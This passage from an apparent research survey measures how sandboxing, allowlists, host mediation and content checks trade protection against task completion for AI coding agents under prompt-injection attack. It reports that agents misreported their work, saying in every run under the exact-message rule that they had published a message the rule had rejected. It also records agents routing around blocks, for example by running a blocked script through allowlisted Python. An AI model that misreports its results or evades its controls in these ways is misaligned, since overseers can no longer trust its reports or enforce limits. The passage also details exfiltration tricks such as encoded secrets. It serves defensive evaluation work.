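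These totals include cached input tokens, which providers usually charge less for, so the bill would not rise in proportion. Output tokens, which have no such discount, rose by 33% with the allowlist and 37% with network isolation.

A control can instead reduce spending by preventing agents from doing their work. Read-only mode cut input tokens by nearly half in the five harnesses with complete figures, probably because agents that couldn't edit anything had less to do.

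As in the Boundary-Bench runs, much of the additional use probably comes from agents trying other ways to do what a control has blocked. Some of these attempts helped the attacker. In one run, an agent in Qwen Code used Python, which was on the allowlist, to run a blocked script. Another run of the same task passed every utility check without that script, so the workaround did not benefit the user.

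All the results come from one model and a fixed set of attacks. With a model that resisted these attacks better, each control would prevent fewer successful attacks but might reduce utility by about as much.

### Letting a trusted program send the request

If an agent fails too many tasks without network access, a framework can use host mediation, which keeps the agent isolated while a program outside the sandbox sends approved requests for it. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) measured how much of the lost work this restores and how much risk it reintroduces.

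Suppose an agent has to upload a status report to the company's reporting service. The request takes the following path:

1. The agent asks to send a message to the service.
2. A guard checks the destination and finds it on the approved list.
3. The mediator sends the message from the host, because the sandbox has no connection of its own.

If a project document tells the agent to attach a file that contains a password, the guard still approves the request because the destination is the same, and the mediator delivers the password. Singh and Srinivasa point out that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent to it.

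They ran one agent, based on a small Gemma 4 model on a local machine, through 110 runs and then a larger set of 300. Each task ran twice in each configuration. The harmless columns count runs in which there was no attack and the agent completed its task:

| Configuration | Harmful runs, first set | Harmless runs completed | Harmful runs, larger set | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
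| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Strict sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediation | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The strict sandbox stopped all the harm the researchers could observe, but every harmless task that required an upload failed. The first set had one such task out of four and the larger set had six out of twelve, which explains the losses of 25% and 50%. The choice of tasks determined those percentages, as it did for network isolation in HarnessSecurity-Bench.

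Mediation restored all the uploads but also let through some attacks that sent secrets to the approved service. Attack runs were still harmful less often than with no controls.

The check in the last row rejects any message that contains a complete line from the file of secrets. It stopped both leaks in the first set. In the larger set, the check missed two leaks, both from the same task, because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate experiment, encoded secrets also got past the check.

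Singh and Srinivasa then tried listing what the agent may send instead of what it may not. In a follow-up of 12 runs, a rule that allowed only a few exact messages blocked both attacks. It also blocked both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in an unexpected form. A revised rule accepted the different forms of line break and still checked the content. In four more runs, both uploads succeeded and both attacks failed.

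The revised rule suggests that message content can be protected without reducing the number of completed tasks. But the rule allows only one fixed public message to one address, and most reports contain text that nobody can list in advance.

The evidence is thin. The attacks didn't adapt to the controls. Some never succeeded even without controls, so a zero doesn't always mean a control prevented harm. The strict sandbox had no harm in 36 runs in the larger set, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% on these tasks. Singh and Srinivasa work at Suprep AI Labs, and the mediator was their own test program. A commercial mediator might also check content.

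### Why some controls are cheap and others expensive

All three studies fit Zhu and colleagues' explanation of their own results. They argue that a control lowers task performance a lot when legitimate and harmful actions need the same capability, but only a little when the control can distinguish between them.

A security control provides protection when it blocks harmful actions, and it hinders legitimate work when it blocks actions that the work needs. An ideal control would block every harmful action and no needed ones, but many controls can distinguish actions only by the capability they use. For example, a control that blocks all downloads stops harmful downloads as well as those that a task needs.

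In one network-isolation task, the agent had to repair a project's dependencies by downloading a package whose installation also sent data to the attacker. In Claude Code, isolation cut attack success from 100% to zero and utility from 96% to 76%. In a run that the researchers examined, the agent never obtained the package, so it installed nothing and no data was stolen. The local code still passed all its tests.

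The cost also depends on whether the agent has another way to do the work:

| Situation | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and harmful actions need the same capability, and there is no other route | Downloading a required package with the network off | The attack and the task both fail |
| Legitimate work has a slower route | Building a tool in the project folder because the agent can't install it normally | The agent may still finish, but it uses more time and money |
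| The control recognizes the harmful action | Refusing a command that copies a signing key | The attack fails and the task continues |
| The harmful action would also spoil the user's work | Keeping the key out of a report that must not contain it | The attack fails and utility rises |

The last row shows why the denylist raised utility. Agents passed 29 more utility checks with it on, and 15 of those concerned reports that no longer contained the signing key. This kind of gain is possible only during an attack, so it gives no reason to expect a denylist to improve ordinary work.

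In two of the three tasks, MCP permissions removed a tool that only the attacker needed, and attack success fell to zero in almost every harness. In the third, the attacker used false business records to try to make the agent delete evidence through the database tool, which the agent also needed for its legitimate work. Every attack check in that task succeeded in Claude Code, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, even with the permissions on. A rule that stops this attack would have to distinguish between operations inside the database.

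A control can therefore block less legitimate work if it receives more information. A network switch responds only to a program's attempt to connect, an allowlist of domains also checks the destination, and a content rule checks what the program is sending. However, somebody has to write the more detailed rules and keep them up to date. Closer checking can also cost more money. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens, and a tester and reviewer together roughly tripled the number of model calls in a coding team.

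These differences matter for default settings because about half of the controls confirmed in the 40-harness survey are opt-in, and users probably won't turn on the ones that reduce task completion or raise spending. On this evidence, a command denylist would be a reasonable default, even though attackers can often bypass it. Full network isolation is easier to justify when a separate setup phase has already fetched what the task needs.

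### What the results mean for several agents

None of the three studies compares one agent with a team. Singh and Srinivasa used one agent throughout. Several harnesses in the other two studies can start subagents, but neither study reports whether they did. The figures are evidence about harnesses that teams also use, but applying them to a team requires some guesswork.

Even a small loss for each agent could become a large one for the team. If a task needs n agents to do their parts in sequence, and each succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that all of them succeed is:

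sⁿ

Suppose a control lowers each agent's chance of completing its part from 98% to 93%. If a team needs all four of its agents to succeed, its chance of finishing falls from about 92% to 75%, a loss of 17 points compared with 5 for each agent. Real agents don't fail independently, and a reviewer can send bad work back, so the true loss could be smaller. Sending work back requires more model calls, though.

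Workarounds may also be harder to share than ordinary installations. In one Boundary-Bench task, agents had to install a statistics package and use it to analyse data. Under the strict policy, they nearly always got the right estimates, but all 36 runs failed because each agent had put the package where only its own script could find it. A tester agent that started a new process would presumably be unable to find the package, just as the grader was. It might then report a fault in correct code, or spend more money building the package again. A shared folder of approved tools would avoid this, as long as agents that read untrusted text couldn't change it.

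A team may have one advantage, because its agents don't all need the same capabilities. One agent could download packages in an environment without any secrets, while another wrote code without a network connection. The project would still get its packages, but a malicious installation script would have little to steal. The attacker's code could still reach the second agent inside a package, so that agent would need its own sandbox. CapScope applies a similar principle by giving each agent separate grants. In its small test, this led to slightly fewer completed repairs but added a lot of time.

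Refusals could also mislead the rest of a team. In all four runs with the exact-message rule, the rule rejected an upload and the agent reported that it had published the message. An orchestrator that relied on this report would mark the job as done and start the next one, so it should check with the receiving service that the message arrived.
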